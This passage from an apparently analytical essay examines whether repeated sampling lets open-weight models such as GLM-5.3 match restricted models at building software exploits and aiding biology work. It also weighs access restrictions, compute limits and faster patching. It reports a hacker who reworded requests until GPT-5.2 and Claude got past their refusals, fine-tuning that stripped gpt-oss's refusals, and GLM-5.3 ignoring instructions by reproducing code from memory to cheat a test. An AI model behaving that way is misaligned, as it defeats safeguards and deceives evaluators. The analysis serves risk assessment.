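Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, produced a working Chrome attack for $20.40. The two results are compatible because the models had different starting points.

| Target | What the model started with | Outcome | Cost |
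|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (GLM-5.3-Flash) | Information about two known flaws | A reliable attack combining both | $20.40, eight hours and about 20 minutes of a researcher's attention |
| Unnamed browser (GLM-5.3) | A copy of the browser, no known flaws | A page that reads a visitor's files | About a day |
| Firefox (GLM-5.3) | Public fixes that had not reached users | Six of six releases compromised | About $1,000 each, after more than $100,000 of research |
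| Chrome (GLM-5.3) | Similar to the Firefox test | No working attack | About $100,000 |

In the $20.40 experiment, a researcher had already chosen two flaws for the model to combine. The result shows that a small open-weight model can do the skilled work of turning known flaws into an attack, which would threaten people who haven't installed the latest updates. In Epoch AI's test, the model had to find every flaw the attack needed in the current version by itself. If GLM-5.3 could exploit a flaw from the patch gap but found no way past Chrome's other protections, it would still fail the test. That is one plausible explanation for the result, though the model may have failed earlier.

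The $20.40 covers only the model's usage at Z.ai's prices. It leaves out the researcher's time and, more importantly, whatever it cost other people to discover the two flaws.

GLM-5.3 might still be capable of such an attack despite the Chrome failure. Even if the whole $100,000 had gone on attempts at $1,000 each, about a hundred failures would be consistent with a 3% success rate. At that rate, one success would cost about $33,000 on average, which a well-funded group could easily afford. Part of the money probably went on preparation, which would mean fewer attempts and leave even higher success rates possible. Ament and colleagues make a similar point, adding that better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out a few days later.

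Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, built working attacks on Chrome, as well as Safari, Windows and Linux, in controlled tests in October, according to *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026). The test conditions differed from Epoch AI's, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the model.

### Other tests, and answers from memory

Independent tests of GLM-5.3 are useful because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. CAISI published its assessment on September 17. Antipov reports that GLM-5.3 had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model and was about four months behind the leading US models, some of which are available only to selected users.

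CAISI had also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier, so GLM-5.3 kept pace without gaining on it. On Epoch AI's index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the lag was a few months longer in October.

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at building exploits as the previous model (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). This agrees with the rise in Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores.

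Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In these scenarios, the model moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. Because a single success was enough, the result shows how many scenarios the model completed but not how reliably it could do so.

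Irregular also found that a model can pass tests that use public code by remembering the code. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helps because any difference from the original points to the planted flaw. The instructions allowed this. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Irregular treats this as cheating, and has seen closed models rely on remembered code too.

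ExploitBench may have a similar problem, because its flaws are public and working exploits exist for some of them. A model trained on those exploits could score well without being able to write new ones. This is much less of a concern for the Firefox test. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, and the releases under attack appeared in September and October, so the model can't have memorised those fixes. It may have remembered older Firefox code, as a human expert would.

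### Better training or more attempts?

By Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits at roughly the same rate as Mythos Preview over the same number of attempts. GLM-5.2 scored near zero in the same kind of test, and the improvement did not depend on extra attempts. Z.ai kept the same base model, and according to Antipov, the gain came from further training with new practice environments and longer sequences of tasks.

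Accounts differ on how much of that training was about hacking. Axios mentions deliberate practice on hacking tasks, while KrASIA reports that Z.ai calls the abilities "emergent" and did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model. Both accounts can be true if security tasks were one part of a broad programme. Either way, the abilities come from training, and a user gets the benefit on the first attempt.

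Training and sampling overlap, though, because reinforcement learning also relies on many attempts. It suits exploits well because a program can check whether they work. Z.ai may have made a huge number of attempts during training so that users don't have to. If so, GLM-5.2 may already have been able to build some of these exploits on rare occasions, and training made those successes common. But practice on easier tasks can also teach a model skills that carry over to tasks it never solved before. In that case, GLM-5.2 would not have built these exploits in any number of attempts.

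Results from other models show how much success depends on the target's defences. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, covers 898 repaired flaws and by default switches off some of the protections around the target. Cheng and colleagues report that, with two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 36, including cases where the model used a flaw other than the intended one. If all the tasks were equally hard, seven attempts by Opus 4.6 would match one by Mythos Preview. The true number is higher because difficulty varies, but Opus 4.6 clearly succeeds often enough for repeated sampling to help.

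On ExploitBench, where the sandbox stays on, Opus 4.6 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of its 246 runs in May. At 95% confidence, its average success rate is at most 1.2%. At that rate, it would need about 12 attempts to have the same chance of success as one attempt by Mythos Preview. At 0.1% it would need almost 150, and if it cannot escape the sandbox, no number of attempts would be enough.

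To isolate the effect of sampling, a tester would give an older open-weight model 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts as a newer one. GLM-5.2 is the natural choice for the older model because it shares a base model with GLM-5.3 and has been public since June. GLM-5.3 had ten attempts at each ExploitBench flaw, so GLM-5.2 would get 100 to 10,000, with the same scaffold and turn limit.

The nearest comparison so far, in Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, varies the training instead. The two models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, also share a base model. GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs throughout the test, and Iozzo concluded that the later stages of training mattered more than a model's architecture. A good harness (scaffold) also closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Opus on the harder programs. These results are about finding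 flaws, not exploiting them, but they show why the scaffold has to stay the same.

At an assumed $5 per run, the full experiment would cost about $20,000 for 100 attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and about $2 million for 10,000 attempts at each. A tester could save money by starting with the flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited most often. ExploitBench's 16 automatic checks show how far each failed run got, so the tester could also use them to estimate low success rates from fewer runs. For example, if one run in 50 escaped the sandbox and one in 20 of those went on to run arbitrary code, the tester could estimate a success rate of one in 1,000 from a few thousand runs.

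If GLM-5.2 reached GLM-5.3's coverage with a hundred times as many attempts, anyone with enough money could have had much of this ability in June, two months before Z.ai trained it into a model. If all of the first 4,100 attempts failed, GLM-5.2's average success rate would almost certainly be below 0.07%, so it would need at least 170 attempts to match one attempt by GLM-5.3. In that case, an attacker in June would have done better to wait for the next release.

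## Does repeated sampling work for biology?

Repeated sampling works well for exploits because a program can check them, but testing a laboratory plan usually takes real materials and often weeks of work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on real experiments.

Poor technique also makes failures hard to interpret. If a novice follows a sound plan correctly only one time in five, one failure is almost no evidence against the plan, and it takes 14 failures in a row to reject it with 95% confidence. Rejecting a good answer matters little when new attempts take little time, but in a laboratory the next good plan may take weeks to test.

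### When checking costs more than generating

Generating an answer costs little. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports results on a test in which models analyse real biological data to recover facts that the test's makers removed, such as where a sample came from. In November, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 72.6% at $1.06 per task, and the top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 81.1% at $2.95.

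Suppose a laboratory plan costs about the same to generate, $1 with the weaker model and $3 with the stronger one. Suppose also that 5% of the weaker model's plans work and 10% of the stronger model's do (both rates are invented). With checking included, the cost-of-pass (the average cost per success) is:

| Cost of checking one plan | Weaker model | Stronger model | Share of the weaker model's total spent on checking |
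|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 | $30 | 0% |
| $1 | $40 | $40 | 50% |
| $10 (a few minutes of an expert's time) | $220 | $130 | 91% |
| $1,000 (a laboratory test) | $20,020 | $10,030 | 99.9% |

The weaker model is cheaper only if each check costs less than $1. At $1,000 per check, it would cost twice as much as the stronger model even if it were free to run, because it needs twice as many checks. An open-weight model may not even be cheaper to run. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, scored 79.6% on the same benchmark at $0.37 per task.

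Experts can reduce the number of laboratory tests by reading the plans first and rejecting bad ones. If an expert recognises four out of five bad plans, only about 5 of the weaker model's 20 plans need testing, while a novice may have to test all 20. The model's confidence is little help in choosing among them. Vals AI found that when models were wrong, they usually answered confidently instead of expressing doubt.

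### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computation but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

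The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On average, it did about as well as o3 in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. Even with training aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it was still worse at this than human experts. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests.

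The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded the retrained model had not reached the company's High threshold in either area. The comparison with o3 understates how far gpt-oss was from the frontier, because OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues report results for several attempts, but they measured them differently in biology and hacking. In biology, they had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This did not improve accuracy on either of the two tests they tried. In hacking, they counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. They extended a fitted curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

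The biology result therefore doesn't show how often the right answer appeared among the attempts, and it might have appeared often but lost the vote. Voting is still the more realistic measure for a novice, who has no answer key or quick way to test answers. Wallace and colleagues also note that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning. Repeated attempts are unlikely to help a model that never learned the necessary facts.

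### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. The tasks required skills with both medical and harmful uses. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

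The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and those with AI could keep asking it for new answers. But the laboratory was open to them for only 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues could examine the effect of heavier AI use on only one task, and people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at it.

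The trial also illustrates how hard it is to recognise a good plan. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Experts might benefit more from the same models, but the trial didn't include any.

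AI did seem to help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, participants with AI were more likely to reach the step, and they finished one task about six days earlier on average. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Few people completed the core set, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and can't rule out a substantial benefit.

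All the models in the trial are now more than a year old. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken its written biology tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model scored higher than any earlier model on three of the four knowledge tests.

These scores don't show how much a novice would now achieve in a laboratory. Models had already beaten experts on some written tests before the trial, and the novices who used them still rarely finished. But newer models could help novices by getting the first answer right more often, so that novices have less need to recognise wrong ones. Extra attempts with an older model can't help in this way, because the novice would still have to choose among the answers. A new trial with current models would be much more informative than another written test.

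### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models have probably overtaken the closed models that the novices used. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 also did not refuse any of SaferAI's biology tasks that had both harmless and harmful uses.

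CAISI used a different set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but many more than the US models did with their safeguards on, and it gave more detailed answers than the US models. However, CAISI scored only whether the models were willing to answer and how detailed their answers were. A long, specific answer could score well and still be wrong, and a novice would probably not notice.

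On the data-analysis benchmark, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, 5.5 points below the best model. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure and closed models' filters block some biology tasks. A second attempt at each task could plausibly raise Kimi's coverage above the leader's single-attempt score. But where the two attempts disagreed, a user without the answer key would still have to choose between them.

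These results suggest that the gap on written and computer-based work is small enough for a modest number of attempts to matter, provided the user can recognise a right answer. None of them measures how an open-weight model performs when it gets hundreds of attempts at biology tasks.

The gap might not stay small. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, predicts that shortages of biological data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. If a closed model leads because its developer has exclusive measurements, repeated sampling from an open-weight model can't supply that missing data.

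### Where a low success rate is enough

Some laboratories are built to test many candidates at once, and a low success rate is normal for them. The Latent Labs Team's *Latent-X* (2025) explains that traditional drug discovery screens millions of molecules to find a few that work. The team's design model needed only 30 to 100 laboratory tests per target.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, gives a harmless example of this with a general-purpose model. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, and specialised models turned the designs into sequences and chose which ones to test. Laboratory tests of 322 designs detected binding in 35 (10.9%), with at least one success for every target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that this rate is below the 19% reported in the original paper on a specialised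 design program.

A lower success rate hardly matters to a laboratory that can test a hundred designs in one batch. At a success rate of 10.9%, 20 designs have about a 90% chance of including at least one that binds, if all the designs are equally likely to succeed. A model with a third of that success rate would need 63 designs for the same chance, and those still fit in one batch.

Targets vary in difficulty, though, just as benchmark tasks do. In a similar project by Anthropic, 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets, but none of the 90 designs for one protein did (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). Ninety failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 3.3%, so a larger batch might have included a working design, or the models might have been unable to produce one. On another target, the less capable Opus 4.8 succeeded where Mythos Preview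 failed, and Anthropic couldn't explain why.

Binding is convenient to screen for because a laboratory can measure it the same way for every design. But it is only an early step towards a useful drug, which must also be safe and effective in the body. The novices in the trial, by contrast, had to complete several different tasks by hand, so testing a hundred plans would have meant doing the work a hundred times.

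### Could checking become cheap?

Automated laboratories could reduce the cost of each test. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, and the model used the results of each round of experiments to plan the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The system ran 36,000 reactions in six months, or about 200 a day, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026).

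The project was repeated sampling with a real laboratory as the verifier, although the model also learned from earlier results, which independent attempts can't do. But it involved only one protein, and people still had to intervene at times. A robot can cheaply test thousands of variations on one procedure when they all use the same equipment and measurement. A different procedure may need new equipment, and some results are hard for a machine to measure. In May 2026, NTI still considered the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and the physical work of a laboratory a significant constraint.

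Predictive software costs even less because it can score a design without laboratory work. If 1% of a model's designs would bind and software raised that share to 10% among the designs it selected, the laboratory would need about 10 tests per success instead of 100. Users could then generate far more designs than they could test, which is when repeated sampling is most useful.

But this kind of software accepts many false positives. In OpenAI's experiment, 89% of the candidates selected by specialised models showed no binding in the laboratory. Generating more designs would not change that share unless the software also became stricter or more accurate. On a computer-scored test, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% from the specialised design program, but laboratory tests have yet to confirm the improvement.

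Prediction also depends on past measurements, so it should work best for properties that laboratories have measured many times. Protein binding is one of these, but many steps in a longer biological project depend on properties that have been measured less. If a project has five steps that each work half the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time. A perfect, easy-to-run check that made one step certain to succeed would raise this to only about 6%. Repeated sampling could make a large difference to biological misuse if most of the difficult steps had such checks, or if the one step that stops most people had one.

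## What can access restrictions still achieve?

If open-weight models catch up with a restricted model within months, restricting access can only delay the spread of its capabilities. AISI defends restrictions on the grounds that this delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before the same abilities spread without safeguards. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Defenders had less than five months between the announcement of that model on April 7 and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

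Repeated sampling can leave defenders less time to prepare than the measured lag, which assumes equal attempts for both models. An attacker needs only one success, so the preparation time ends when an open-weight model first succeeds at a price the attacker can pay. For exploits, which attackers can test on a private copy of the software, that could be months before the open-weight model matches the restricted one with equal attempts. Extra attempts save much less time in laboratory work. Even for exploits, the effect may have been small in 2026, since GLM-5.2 almost never produced a complete exploit.

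### What Project Glasswing fixed

After a month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two releases earlier.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain such software, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) shows how far the work had got by November 2, counting flaws of all severities:

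| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 of them without outside review) | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace, and that it knows of many confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

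VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to Anthropic's records, where 217 findings have the status "fixed". The count of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft made in their own products, and outsiders can't see those fixes.

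The partners' own total is far larger. In October, Anthropic said its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. But verifying a flaw doesn't fix it, and nobody outside these companies can check the figure. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the early finds and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

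In open-source software, defenders used the preparation time mostly to find flaws. By early September, about a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic had counted 421 fixes, though VulnCheck couldn't reconcile that figure with the published records. Anyone who rediscovered a flaw that defenders had found but not fixed could still exploit it.

Anthropic's business customers did some of the fastest patching without a restricted model. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 software flaws. They were fast mainly because they were repairing their own code.

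### Does restriction hurt defenders more?

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restriction harms defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, own more computing hardware, and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional methods. With open-weight models only a few months behind, they are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse, and would have American companies publish stronger open-weight models.

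Repeated sampling supports Saxe's claim that attackers can manage without closed models, at least for work they can test themselves. It also gives defenders an advantage he doesn't mention. A software company can run a thousand scans before a release, and every user benefits from the fixes. But sampling also helps unskilled attackers, who gain more from AI than the expert teams in his argument, because those teams could already break into systems without it. Glasswing's results are another problem for his argument, because maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports they had, and wider access would have produced more.

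Anthropic has since moved towards restricting uses and users instead of whole models. The Hacker News reports how its three levels of access affected Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 tasks of CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks. Users without approval got no help with any task. Defence teams at the lowest level were blocked on 46 tasks. Approved testers at the middle level had no tasks blocked, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. So approved attack testers get the model's full ability, while ordinary defenders get little help in simulating an attack.

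Anthropic also scans some customers' code with Claude Mythos 5 and returns only the findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This directly limits repeated sampling, because these customers can't run the model a thousand times against another company's network. They could still submit another company's code, so the protection depends partly on whether Anthropic checks who owns the code.

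### Have open models made the debate moot?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail, and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. His main example is a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions, and the models worked out the rest. Uren argues that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine.

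Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted. This is repeated sampling against a safeguard, and it works as long as a refusal has no further consequences. There was about one flag per hundred sessions, so a developer that suspended accounts after the first flag would have stopped him after about 100 sessions on average. He could have opened another account, and honest security testers would have lost theirs too, but a developer can suspend users only if its model is closed.

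The case shows that ordinary hacking doesn't need a restricted model. Withholding Mythos Preview may still have been useful, because breaking into poorly protected companies is much easier than building new exploits for a browser. Uren made his argument in June, when no open-weight model was good at exploits, and it became much stronger two months later with GLM-5.3.

By early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, could argue that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws, which people called "Black October", came next, followed by a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote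 on October 30 that he still largely held his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult adjustment.

Disclosures are a poor measure of harm, because they also rise when defenders work harder. Of 442 publicly recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers had exploited only two by November. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed the useful ones in time. Some attacks do seem to involve AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions an attack on US water systems that used a script apparently written by an AI model. But that report appeared on August 27, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so it isn't evidence about the effects of their release. In later cases it may be impossible to tell which model an attacker used, because a model running on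 a private machine sends no records to its developer.

A month without a serious attack is also weak evidence. If GLM-5.3 led to one serious attack every three months on average, there would still be a 72% chance of seeing none in the first month. Attackers who rely on many attempts need time to set up a test environment, run the search and choose a target, and the best-funded groups have reasons to stay hidden. Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For Epoch AI's Firefox attack, someone would still have to get victims to visit the malicious page, and more attempts at building the exploit don't help with that.

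### Testing at several budgets before release

Developers rely partly on tests to decide whether to restrict a model, and a test with a handful of attempts can miss an ability that an attacker would find with a thousand. A developer could report success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the cost of each. This matters most before an open-weight release, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if the first estimate was too low. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need on hacking challenges.

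After release, however, the attempts of all attackers add up. Suppose a model builds a certain exploit once in 100,000 runs. A developer who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a thousand attackers each make a thousand attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed and can then sell or publish the exploit. For rare successes, developers therefore cannot test every number of attempts that matters, but they can still make a rough estimate by multiplying the success rates of separate steps.

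A threshold could account for repeated sampling by setting a cost limit. For example, a developer might treat a model as dangerous if using it to produce a working exploit for a current browser costs less than $10,000, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. For biology, the total would also have to include the cost of laboratory tests.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own service on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that this safeguard was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their models' strongest hacking abilities. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells a competing product, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models this good at hacking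 would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Two weeks may be enough to find many flaws, since independent runs can happen at once. The partners would also be searching with the model that attackers were about to get. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in one run out of 50, attackers will soon find it too, so it makes sense to fix that flaw first. With a stronger restricted model, the partners would find more flaws but wouldn't learn which ones the open-weight model can find.

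The delay was much too short to fix the flaws. Anthropic's average of two weeks per fix would take up the whole delay, even if partners reported every flaw on the first day. The software industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. A 90-day delay would have given maintainers a more realistic chance, but it would also have made users wait longer for a model with many harmless uses.

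No delay can address flaws that become known later, such as those GLM-5.3 identified from Mozilla's autumn fixes. But a careful search in August might have found the unpublished Firefox flaw that several of its attacks used.

### Limits on training compute

Another approach is to stop anyone from making a dangerous model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that limits training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and require approval and oversight from 10^22. It would also prohibit post-training, the stages that refine a finished base model, above 10^23 FLOPs.

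Toby Ord has raised two objections to limits on training compute. A developer could stay under the limit and then use so much compute for inference that a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs performs like one trained with 10^27. Or the developer could use large amounts of inference compute to produce high-quality answers, train a better model of similar size on them, and repeat the process.

In reply to the first objection, Ruiloba Portilla says that extra tokens bring diminishing returns in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. A limit on training would therefore still limit what inference can achieve. But his data covers single benchmark runs, not repeated sampling. According to Villalobos and Atkinson, sampling can save at most a factor of 1,000 in training compute on easily checked tasks, which equals the jump from 10^24 to 10^27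 that worries Ord. That saving takes a million times more inference, so a task that normally costs $1 to attempt would cost $1 million, which governments could afford but most criminals could not. Sampling would probably save less than this, because weaker models often stall.

Models under MIRI's limit can already find some software flaws. For example, gpt-oss-20b was one of the models that found the FreeBSD flaw in clearbluejar's test, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly half the prohibited amount. The larger gpt-oss-120b, at about 4.9 × 10^24, would have been illegal. With many attempts and good filtering, a legal model could keep finding some flaws, though probably not the hardest.

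Ord's second objection is harder to answer, and Ruiloba Portilla concedes that it remains a challenge. The cost of reaching a given score on one index of general ability has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, though estimates vary enormously, and cheaper inference lowers the cost of generating training data. Repeated sampling adds to the problem because, if a program can confirm exploits, a developer can make a thousand attempts, keep any that work, and train the next model on them.

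Whether MIRI's limit on post-training would prevent developers from training models on successful attempts depends on what counts as training. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the developer trains on it once, training accounts for about 0.3% of the total computation, assuming each token takes three times as much computation to train on as to generate. Limiting only that share would hardly restrict the process. Counting the attempts made to produce training data would restrict it much more, but inspectors would have to tell those attempts apart from ordinary use. Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's large gains in hacking without training a new base model, which shows why post-training deserves attention.

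### Watching large-scale inference

Since repeated sampling takes computation, governments could require cloud companies to report or investigate customers who run models on a very large scale. This would work best against extreme cases, such as someone who makes a million attempts at one target, because they use enough computation to stand out. A limit on training would force attackers to rely on searches of this size.

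Most of the known results cost far less. A successful Firefox attack, for example, cost about $1,000. A reporting rule that covered such small amounts would also apply to a vast number of ordinary businesses. The amount spent doesn't reveal the purpose either, since an attacker's search of OpenBSD would look much the same as Anthropic's. Discussing the hacker in Addis Ababa, Uren points out that a company can't distinguish criminal hacking from authorised testing without knowing the user's intent.

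A cloud company could look for other signs, such as thousands of runs against software the customer neither makes nor uses. But this would require inspecting what customers do, and many of them choose open-weight models to keep their data private. Attackers could also divide the runs among several cloud companies, because each attempt is independent.

Oversight of cloud companies would miss models run on private hardware, and this gap is larger for small models. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on an ordinary computer, which no inspector would notice. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the weights alone would need ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Oversight would therefore affect the strongest open-weight models most, and it would become less effective as smaller models improve.

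### Faster patching

Restricting access makes success less likely for people who have to use a weaker model, but they can respond by making more attempts. Patching a software flaw removes it, so no model can exploit it on an updated machine, however many attempts it makes.

Partial patching is more vulnerable to repeated sampling. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a scan has a 0.1% chance of finding each one. An attacker would need about ten scans to find one. If defenders fix 90 flaws, the attacker would need about a hundred scans. At $20 per scan, the price of finding a flaw rises from about $200 to $2,000, which would stop few serious attackers. The increase may be greater in practice, since defenders tend to find and fix the easy flaws first and leave the ones that weaker models rarely notice.

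Disclosure deadlines for software flaws are getting shorter. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's team that searches for unknown flaws, will now publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028. A deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but it also gives attackers a description of any flaw that is still open. A model can then skip the search and use all its attempts on the exploit, where each attempt is easy to check.

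The case for short deadlines depends on how soon someone else would find the flaw. VulnCheck reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from 2 to about 1,670 between September and November, and believes that other people are finding the same flaws first. Some of these duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice. To the extent that VulnCheck is right, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects less than it used to.

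Attackers can also finish before any of these deadlines. GLM-5.3's quickest attack on a Firefox release took 12 hours, and a hundred attempts run in parallel take about as long as one. Companies can't usually write, test and distribute a fix in that time. Mozilla could reduce the risk by keeping its fixes out of the public source code until users can install them, so that attackers start later.

Speed also has drawbacks. The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws. Maintainers are also short of time and spend much of it on false or exaggerated reports. By VulnCheck's count, the developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Paying people to review and repair open-source code might therefore reduce risk more than finding further flaws.

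### Weaknesses in cryptography

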